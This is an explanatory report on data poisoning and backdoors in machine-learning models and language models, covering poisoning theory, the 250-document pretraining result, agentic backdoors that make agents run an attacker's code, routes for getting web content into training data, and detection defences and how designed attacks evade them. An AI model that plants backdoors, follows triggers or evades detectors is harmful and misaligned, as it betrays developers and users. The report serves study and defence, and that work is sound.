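# Why no foolproof defence against data poisoning exists, and what security costs in model capability

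## What is data poisoning, and what would a foolproof defence have to do?

Data poisoning means adding, altering or removing training data to make a machine-learning model behave as an attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model and can slip material into the data that someone else will use to train it. Researchers have poisoned spam filters, road-sign detectors and language models in this way, and in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that developers have "no foolproof defense" against such manipulation. They still have none, and *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, concludes that no single layer of defence reliably prevents poisoning.

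### How data become behaviour

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training needs a set of examples and a penalty for outputs that differ from the answers supplied. An algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the total penalty. It looks for the weights θ that minimise Σ L(F_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its supplied answer, F_θ(xᵢ) the model's output and L the penalty. Anyone who writes an example adds a term to this sum, and the sum contains no information about which terms came from honest people.

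Large language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. Post-training uses smaller, more carefully assembled datasets. The model learns to imitate good answers, and people judge which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards answers that score well on those judgements.

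Outsiders can reach both stages, but pretraining is easier to reach. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that anyone can publish a web page that later ends up in pretraining data. Tampering with post-training usually takes some access to the developer's pipeline, but organisations often collect instructions and answers from crowdworkers and open-source communities. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how hard these contributions are to vet. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note that people who build datasets often invite outsiders to contribute, whereas ordinary computer security keeps them out with firewalls and passwords.

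### A spam filter with a hidden exception

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the standard illustration. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and an attacker adds another 100 to the training data. (The numbers are made up.) All 100 are typical spam, but they carry an invisible mark, such as a special character, and are labelled "not spam".

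For unmarked mail, the 5,000 correctly labelled pieces of spam outweigh the attacker's 100 examples. But only the attacker's examples carry the mark, so no other training data contradicts them on marked mail. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore reduce the total penalty by learning to block spam unless it has the mark. The attacker can then get new spam through by adding the mark. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

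The company will probably test the filter before using it, on messages it kept out of training. Suppose the filter sorts 980 of 1,000 such messages correctly. A filter trained without the poison would do about as well, since none of the test messages carries the mark. In general, the measured error is (1 − q) × (error on ordinary mail) + q × (error on marked mail), where q is the share of test messages with the mark. If q is one in 10,000, passing 95% of marked spam adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the measured error. Accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal the poison either, because the filter fits the attacker's labels too.

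The attacker cares about a different measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. In the spam example, it is the share of marked spam that gets through. Manoj and Blum build their formal definition around this rate, with three conditions: the mark must not change whether a message is really spam, some model in the class under consideration must fit the clean and poisoned examples together without error, and the trained model must misclassify marked messages with at least a chosen probability.

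### What attackers want, and what they control

Besides a backdoor, an attacker may want general damage or a single targeted error. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated both attacks on SpamBayes, a real filter that scores words by how often they appear in spam and in legitimate mail. Their general attack used spam filled with everyday vocabulary, so the filter learned to count ordinary words as evidence of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on.

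The targeted version aimed to keep one particular message from reaching its recipient, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and varied how much of the target's wording the attacker could guess. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. This percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

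Some of these goals are much more visible than others. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes general damage as usually detectable because it shows up in standard performance figures. One missing email hardly changes average performance, and a backdoor may not change it at all.

The marked spam is dirty-label poison because its labels are wrong, and a person who reread the messages could notice. Clean-label poison has labels or answers that look correct. The messages in the SpamBayes experiments were clean-label poison because they were spam and were labelled "spam". Clean-label attacks suit an attacker who can submit examples but cannot choose their labels, such as someone who uploads malicious software to a shared database where antivirus tools label it. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but the attacker they require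 is more realistic.

The attack budget is the amount of data the attacker can corrupt, which researchers state either as a number of examples or as a share of the data. The share can depend heavily on the unit used to measure it. In the SpamBayes study, 204 attack messages were 2% of the messages but, in one variant, contained about 6.4 times as many words and symbols as the entire original training set.

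For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples may be a better measure than their share of the training data. Manoj and Blum proved that, in a simplified setting, the number an attacker needs depends on the complexity of the class of models and the desired success rate, not on the amount of clean data. The poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero as clean data is added, and the attack still works. Experiments on language models have since found something similar. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested.

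### Poisoning is not prompt injection

Poisoning is easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which an attacker places malicious instructions in the text that a finished model receives. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. This can work because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Unlike poisoning, prompt injection leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the assistant behaves normally when the email is not in its input.

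Poison changes a model's weights, so deleting the original web page or message after training does not undo its effect. The people affected may never have seen that material. The same page could poison a model if a developer collects it for training, or manipulate a model that reads it while working. A backdoor attack also requires somebody to supply a trigger when the model is used, but the trigger can be a meaningless string because the model learned the behaviour during training.

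### From malicious errors to poisoned agents

The theory of data poisoning is older than the attacks. In 1985 Leslie Valiant asked what a learning algorithm could still achieve if an adversary replaced some of its examples. Kearns and Li (1988) studied the question, and the full version of their paper, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), contains a limit that applies to every defence. A defence can guarantee an error rate below ε in the worst case only if the share of malicious examples is smaller than ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, that is about 9%.

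A spam filter illustrates the proof. Suppose there are two rare kinds of message, A and B. In one possible world A is spam and B is legitimate, and in the other the reverse is true. In each world, the rare kind that is spam makes up a share ε of genuine spam, and the other makes up the same share of genuine legitimate mail. The filter trains on a stream of examples labelled "spam", and an adversary controls a share β of that stream. The adversary fills this share with B in the first world and with A in the second. The stream therefore contains one rare kind at the rate ε(1 − β) and the other at the rate β. When β = ε/(1 + ε), those rates are equal and the stream looks identical in both worlds. The adversary poisons the stream of legitimate mail in the same way. No amount of data or computing power can then distinguish the two worlds, so the filter cannot guarantee an error below ε in both.

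Deliberate corruption is harder to defend against than random error. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random at a rate below one half, but that when an adversary corrupts the data, the corrupted share essentially sets a floor on the error. This result concerns overall error, so it is of limited use to a developer worried about backdoors. An attacker who controls a hundredth of a percent of the data cannot raise the floor noticeably. A spam filter can therefore meet a guarantee on overall error and still fail on nearly every message carrying the attacker's trigger, because such messages are almost absent from the mail on which the guarantee is calculated.

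The first known practical attack came later, in 2006 according to NIST, and targeted a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Gmail's spam classifier and Microsoft's chatbot Tay both kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier, and Microsoft withdrew Tay less than 24 hours after release because users had taught it to misbehave.

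Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors to image recognition in *BadNets* (2017). They first trained a network to read handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. When the attack targeted one digit to be misread as another, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of images with the trigger. They then trained a network to recognise US road signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% or 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor.

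Gu and colleagues concluded that "validation testing alone is *not* sufficient", which is plainly right if the tests measure only average accuracy. With one sticker, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Comparison with an honestly trained network would have exposed that drop, but a customer who has outsourced the training has no such network. The attacker in these experiments was a dishonest contractor who could alter the training procedure as well as the data, and so had much more control than somebody who can only post material on the web.

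Research on language models renewed interest in that weaker attacker. In 2023 Wan and colleagues showed that poisoned instruction data could make a chosen phrase trigger a chosen behaviour across several tasks. *TextCloak* (2026) places this result in a wider shift from attacks on classifiers to attacks on language models. Later work found that effects planted in pretraining could survive standard post-training. These studies measured what chatbots wrote, whereas *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poison from the web can lead an AI agent to take a harmful action even after full agent training. A still more ambitious attacker might want to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group.

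### What "foolproof" would require

A foolproof defence against all this would have to meet four conditions together:

1. It protects against every attacker within a stated budget, including one who has studied the defence.
2. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the target.
3. It costs no capability, so the protected model is as accurate and as knowledgeable as an unprotected one trained on clean data.
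4. It works at the scale of real training.

Every known defence fails at least one of these conditions. The first condition has to include the attacker's budget because, by Kearns and Li's theorem, no guarantee is possible once an attacker controls enough of the data. Even when the budget is modest, a defence built for one attack can be useless against another. Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message's effect on the filter and rejecting those that made it noticeably worse, which worked well against their general attack. The marked spam would probably pass that test because it doesn't affect the filter's performance on ordinary mail.

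If the company knew the trigger, the spam problem would be almost trivial, because it could delete every message that contained the mark. Real defenders have to guess, and many methods rely on assumptions about the trigger. Some that NIST reviews try to reconstruct it by assuming it sits at a fixed place in the image. Others need a trustworthy reference. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes defences applied after training as relying on access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data.

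A foolproof defence must also preserve the model's capability. A mail filter that ignored its training data would be immune to poison but useless for sorting mail. Less extreme versions of this trade-off are common. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses a defence that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. It derives an "unavoidable" trade-off, because the defence suppresses poison by reducing the model's capacity to fit data. This result covers one family of defences and does not prove that every defence must reduce capability.

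Methods that would be sensible for a small dataset become impractical for a very large one. One person could recheck the labels on a thousand emails and find the marked spam. But a language model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text, by one estimate that NIST cites. Methods that inspect the finished model can also be impractical at scale, and one of them requires the defender to first train thousands of smaller models for comparison.

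## How little poison is enough, and can outsiders get it into training data?

In October 2025 *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, presented evidence that larger training sets give little protection against simple backdoors. The UK AI Security Institute, which did the work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, called it the largest study of data poisoning so far. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which implied that bigger training sets protect a model by diluting the poison. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker would need to get about 11 billion tokens of text into an 11-trillion-token dataset.

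### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice the standard amount for their size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination with three different random seeds, making 72 models in all.

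The poison trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 50 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing each next token from 50 equally likely ones. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Models of different sizes picked up the backdoor at similar stages of training, after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

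Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table compares this with the number of tokens an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1% of the data, the share Zhang and colleagues used in an earlier pretraining study.

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
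| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 550 billion (extrapolated) | 11 trillion | about 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

From the first row to the second, an attacker who needs a fixed share of the training data has to write about 22 times as many documents, while one who needs 250 documents has no extra work. The second attacker may even have an easier job, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to collect the attacker's pages. Filtering out half the poison would help substantially if the share mattered, but an attacker who needs 250 documents can respond by writing 500. The last row is only a calculation, since Souly and colleagues tested nothing near that scale.

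### Other backdoors, and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, in case their earlier result was peculiar to gibberish. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training, with poisoned examples mixed into the data. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and the share made little difference.

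A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, and when a batch contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates, so putting many poisoned examples in one batch wastes some of them. This is unlikely to hinder a real attacker, whose pages would normally be spread thinly across the training data.

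The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They fitted a curve in which this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that curve, an attacker facing a hundredfold increase in data needs only about three more poisoned examples. The researchers acknowledge that the exact formula is uncertain, because several different curves could fit the same points.

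The team repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

But the number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" only across dataset sizes, and it varied a lot with other training choices. For 80% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the weights. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

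### How far the number generalises

These experiments suggest only that adding clean data does not make simple backdoors much harder to plant in models of up to 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish and switching language are crude behaviours, and more complicated ones may take more poison. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, although simulated safety training weakened them sharply in small trials.

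*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published by Hu and colleagues in October 2026, goes further on both points. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's code. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if it issued the malicious command at least once.

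With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent did so on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, and on 10.5% when it was a meaningless string. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the meaningless string to 2,500 documents, the success rate fell to 1.4%, compared with zero on the same tasks without the trigger. The 1.4% result came from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison succeeded only 0.8% of the time, so the small numbers are noisy.

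That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, and the attacker gained very little from them. Either the more complicated behaviour takes more poison to learn, or post-training removes more of the effect, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for such attacks, because every model trained on the same amount of text. Still, even 1.4% would give a developer with millions of users reason to worry about an agent running a stranger's code.

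False information is another kind of poison, and it needs no trigger. In a *Nature Medicine* study published in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, poisoning 0.001% of the training data raised harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The researchers also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

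The study shows that a very small share of bad medical text can alter a model trained on it without showing up in the usual tests. Its main figure is a share of one dataset, so it doesn't show whether the same number of false articles would work in a dataset a hundred times larger. The team simulated the attack on a public dataset, which cannot have changed popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", although NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, writes that they injected the misinformation into those models.

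For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the poisoned share of the training data does seem to matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared matched language models trained with and without corrupted text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants that changed with the model's size and the length of training.

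Surprisingly, the value of a was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε, and the clean model sits at a well-defined optimum, then Δ should generally grow with ε², because a small shift in the weights near an optimum has almost no first-order effect on the error and the squared term dominates. To explain the discrepancy, they analyse a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. The learner has to limit the influence of such examples to keep out poison, so it loses some of the information in the honest ones.

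In that problem, the exponent depends on the ratio of the learner's data to the number of quantities it must estimate. It is q/(q + 2) when this ratio is fixed and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful, where q is larger if extreme examples are rarer. If q is 4, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth reduces the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. Applying this toy problem to real language models is a hypothesis, but the measurements also show damage shrinking as the poisoned share shrinks. A vandal therefore has to add more poison as training data grows, while somebody planting a simple backdoor apparently does not.

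### From a web page to a training set

All these researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outsider would first have to get a developer to collect it. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was practical for some well-known sources. An attacker could buy expired web addresses that a published dataset still listed, so that anyone who downloaded the dataset later would receive the attacker's content. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of that work, an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models.

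Wikipedia is a small part of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on an ordinary web page would end up in training data. They started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many training datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

To avoid harming real websites, the team worked on archived copies. They replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words and processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, a newer version of the same open dataset. The software that extracts plain text from a web page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Next came rules about features such as length and repetition, which 28.8% of the remaining pages passed. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter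 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters let through 5.5%, so the chance for a page picked at random is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

That is a larger share of documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,000 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this well within reach of automated commenting.

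Posting may be harder than the estimate implies. The team found that only 23% of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account, so a bot without accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages. Some sites also block bots in ways that an archived copy doesn't show.

A bigger problem is that each comment contains so little poison. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment consisted mostly of poison and averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas one of these comments is perhaps 50 tokens in the middle of somebody else's page. Comments on 250 pages would contain about a thirtieth as much poison, and neither study tested whether that is enough.

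The type of poison matters too. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only 1.2% of gibberish poison survived, compared with 65.3% of plain claims that one company or product was better than another. The 250-document result concerns gibberish poison, which rewriting almost eliminates. Poison placed in advertisements did not get through at all, because the page text that crawlers save does not include the advertiser's text.

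Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on claims of this sort, for instance that Boeing is better than Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer than to the same answer with the names swapped. For the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 63.7%. After ordinary instruction training it fell to 53.6%, against 51.3% for a clean model, so most of the effect had gone. Even that lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. Comments look like a plausible way into a dataset, but this experiment gives little reason to think they would sway a finished chatbot.

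### Claims about real systems

Propaganda reaches the archives that developers use. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined the Pravda network in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that the group believes is almost certainly trying to influence language models. By November 2025 Common Crawl, one of these archives, had saved about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier.

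DFRLab tested whether such material gets into a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the opening sentence of a known article and letting it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Using the same test, DFRLab found no trace of a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

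This is good evidence that RT's text was in Meta's training data. The Doppelgänger result shows that being in the archive is not enough. DFRLab could not run the test on the Pravda network, because most of its pages are newer than the model. Its prediction that these pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers is therefore untested. A model that can recite an article when given its first sentence may still answer a question about the same subject correctly.

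The claim about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is weaker. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, February 2025) reported that a short request mentioning Pliny made R1 drop its restrictions while the model had no web access. Pliny is the pseudonym of somebody who is known for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and who keeps a public collection of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The post attributes R1's behaviour to training on that collection and calls it a confirmed case of data poisoning.

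Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator cite as confirmation a tweet in which Figueroa describes the same results. They show no training data and no comparison that would rule out other explanations. R1 may well have trained on the collection, since it was public. But it could also have learned about Pliny from news and social media, or the request might have worked with any name. They could easily have checked by trying an invented name.

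A similar stunt from the same period had a different cause. Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, an Alibaba model, to produce obscene song lyrics. Pliny said the model had used its search tool and found text planted online months before, though some observers attributed the lyrics to poisoned training data. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, who classified the attack as indirect prompt injection. By that account, the planted text reached the model through its input, which doesn't require any change to its weights.

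Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, says on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data on their pages for AI companies' crawlers to follow. According to an anonymous insider who spoke to *The Register*, the data is computer code containing logic errors and other bugs, and the campaign's members work for major US AI companies (reported in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

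The campaign is real, but its effect is unproven. Landymore doesn't say how many sites have joined, names no model that the campaign has harmed, and notes that companies may be able to filter out the material. The 250-document result is also of little help to the campaigners, because they want general damage rather than a backdoor. According to Halder and colleagues' measurements, general damage depends on the share of the training data they can corrupt. The campaign promises "a practically endless stream" of bad code, but developers would have to collect 11 billion tokens of it, and fail to filter them out, for it to make up even 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token dataset.

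## Can poisoned examples be told apart from ordinary ones?

If a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, the obvious defence is to find and delete them before training. Most methods treat poisoned examples as outliers that differ measurably from clean ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that the problem of finding poison has no definite answer unless the defender assumes something about the clean data or the attack. Their examples are images, but the reasoning also applies to text.

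### A trigger is a feature like any other

The argument starts from the claim that a trigger is a feature of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, written as a function φ that equals 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it doesn't. "Contains cat ears" and "carries the attacker's mark" are both features, and training treats them the same way.

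The argument also depends on the claim that ordinary data contain features that behave like triggers. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a class called "tennis ball". Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on the unaltered dataset answer "tennis ball". The researchers point out that this would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. They also cite a 2019 study of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, in which Liu and colleagues found that adding antlers to pictures from other classes made models more likely to answer "deer".

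Khaddaj and colleagues then planted a backdoor that looks like one of these accidents. They added computer-generated hats to some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels, a method called clean-label poisoning. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to label other things as "cat" when a hat was added to them.

Now suppose honest cat owners had contributed the same pictures because they like dressing up their pets. The dataset would be identical but contain no poison, because poisoning is by definition deliberate. A detector that examines only the data must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. To do better, the defender needs other information, such as where the pictures came from, what clean data look like or what sort of trigger an attacker would use.

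A defender who gives up on identifying the attacker's examples still has to decide which features the model should use, and the data alone aren't enough to decide that either. A model that mistakes hats for cats is defective whoever supplied the pictures, but cat ears also make a model answer "cat", and nobody wants to remove that feature.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports finding 315 natural triggers in 56 normally trained models from the internet, with at least one in every model. In one film-review classifier, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of test reviews. In an ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced one particular wrong answer 94% of the time. Existing scanners, which look for planted backdoors, found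 at most 65.

Tao and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to search for these triggers, so some may exploit quirks of a particular model rather than patterns in its training data. But they attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of datasets. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Securing Code Understanding*, after testing models that read and write code in 44 scenarios. The natural triggers in these models are ordinary names in the code that happen to go with a particular answer in the training data. Dataset bias was one cause of these backdoors, while the details of the training procedure made little difference.

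Such triggers might explain some false alarms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme in which several teams built detectors to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The analysts suspected natural triggers but did not establish that these caused the errors. The misjudged models differed from other clean ones in several ways, including how they had been trained.

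### An impossibility theorem and its limits

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It considers a detector that has the entire training set and knows the exact probability distribution of clean data. The detector must decide whether an attacker has replaced some examples with draws from a different distribution, which it doesn't know. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss.

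When the number of possible examples, |X|, is finite, the training set must contain at least roughly

√(β|X| ln(1/(2α)))

examples for the detector to achieve an error rate of α against every allowed attack. Here β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. Pichler and colleagues set α to 10% and β to 0.1%. For black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, the detector would need at least 10¹¹⁶ examples. For a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only in the tens.

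The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all the possibilities, and the attacker draws poison from a secret, random subset of them. Each poisoned example looks just like a clean one. A defender can detect the poison only through repeats, when the same examples appear more often than they would in clean data, and repeats are rare until the number of draws approaches the square root of the subset's size.

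This example also shows why the theorem has little bearing on practical filters. Real photographs are not spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels, and poison without a pattern would not teach a model a useful backdoor. The theorem requires only that the poisoned examples come from a different distribution, not that the attack works. It therefore rules out a detector that succeeds against every attack on every kind of data, but leaves open whether one can succeed against attacks that work on the data developers have. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios.

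According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no existing practical poisoning attack has been formally proved to evade every efficient detector, and some leave visible traces inside the model.

### Four assumptions that defences make

Since every detector has to assume something, the useful question is which assumptions hold up. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four groups.

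| Assumption | A defence that relies on it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poison separates from clean data inside the model | SPECTRE, which looks for unusual groups in the model's internal activity | Attacks designed to mix the groups |
| The trigger has a known form | Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small trigger | Larger triggers that look natural, such as hats |
| Poison conflicts with clean data | Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which assumes that poison never improves accuracy on clean data | Some correctly labelled poison |
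| Useful features are widely supported | Deep Partition Aggregation, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote | Data in which rare examples matter |

The assumption that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones has worked best, but it has also failed most clearly. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before it produces an answer. In a model with a backdoor, the representations of poisoned and clean examples with the same label usually form two clusters, probably because the model learns a very strong signal for the trigger. A defender can train a model on the suspect data, look for a second cluster, delete the examples in it and retrain.

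In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images. Against six known attacks, SPECTRE removed between 96% and 100% of the poisoned images and only 0.2% of the clean ones. The team then designed two attacks to suppress the separation. SPECTRE removed 7% of the poisoned images from one and none from the other. After the model was retrained on the filtered data, the attacks still succeeded on 69% and 95% of images with the trigger.

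Images poisoned by these attacks still differed from ordinary ones. The attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images. Even with 150, someone who knew which images were poisoned could see a difference between the two groups, and a better detector might find it.

SPECTRE can also fail against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. When Khaddaj and colleagues added a simple trigger to 1.5% of CIFAR-10 and changed the labels of those images, the attack succeeded about 88% of the time with or without SPECTRE. They used a different network and five times as much poison as Qi and colleagues, so it isn't clear why the results differed. The discrepancy suggests that near-perfect detection in one experiment may not carry over to another, even on the same dataset.

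Assumptions about the trigger's form are easier to break, because the attacker chooses the form. A defence that looks for small patches of odd pixels would miss a trigger such as a hat. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that an attacker may not need to edit any pictures, in which case a search for signs of digital editing would not find the trigger. Public image collections already contain many photographs in which two objects appear together, and after the researchers relabelled some of these, models learned to treat one of the objects as a trigger.

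The assumption that poison conflicts with clean data is useful because it doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. It resembles Nelson and colleagues' test for spam filters, which rejects messages that make the filter worse. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, Inverse Self-Paced Learning cut the attack success rate to below 1% in six of eight settings. Two of those six used clean-label poison, so correct labels alone aren't enough to defeat the method.

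It did worse in the other two settings, where it cut the attack's success rate from 26% to 10% and from 51% to 26%. In both, the attacker had added a trigger to pictures of the right class without otherwise distorting them. These pictures are still good training examples, so they probably help the model on clean data while also teaching it the trigger.

The fourth group of defences trains the model so that no small set of examples decides an answer, instead of trying to identify poison. This is possible if every feature the model needs appears in more examples than an attacker can control, and it can give a provable guarantee. But many useful features are rare, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that, to keep competitive accuracy, the method can guarantee robustness against only a limited number of poisoned examples.

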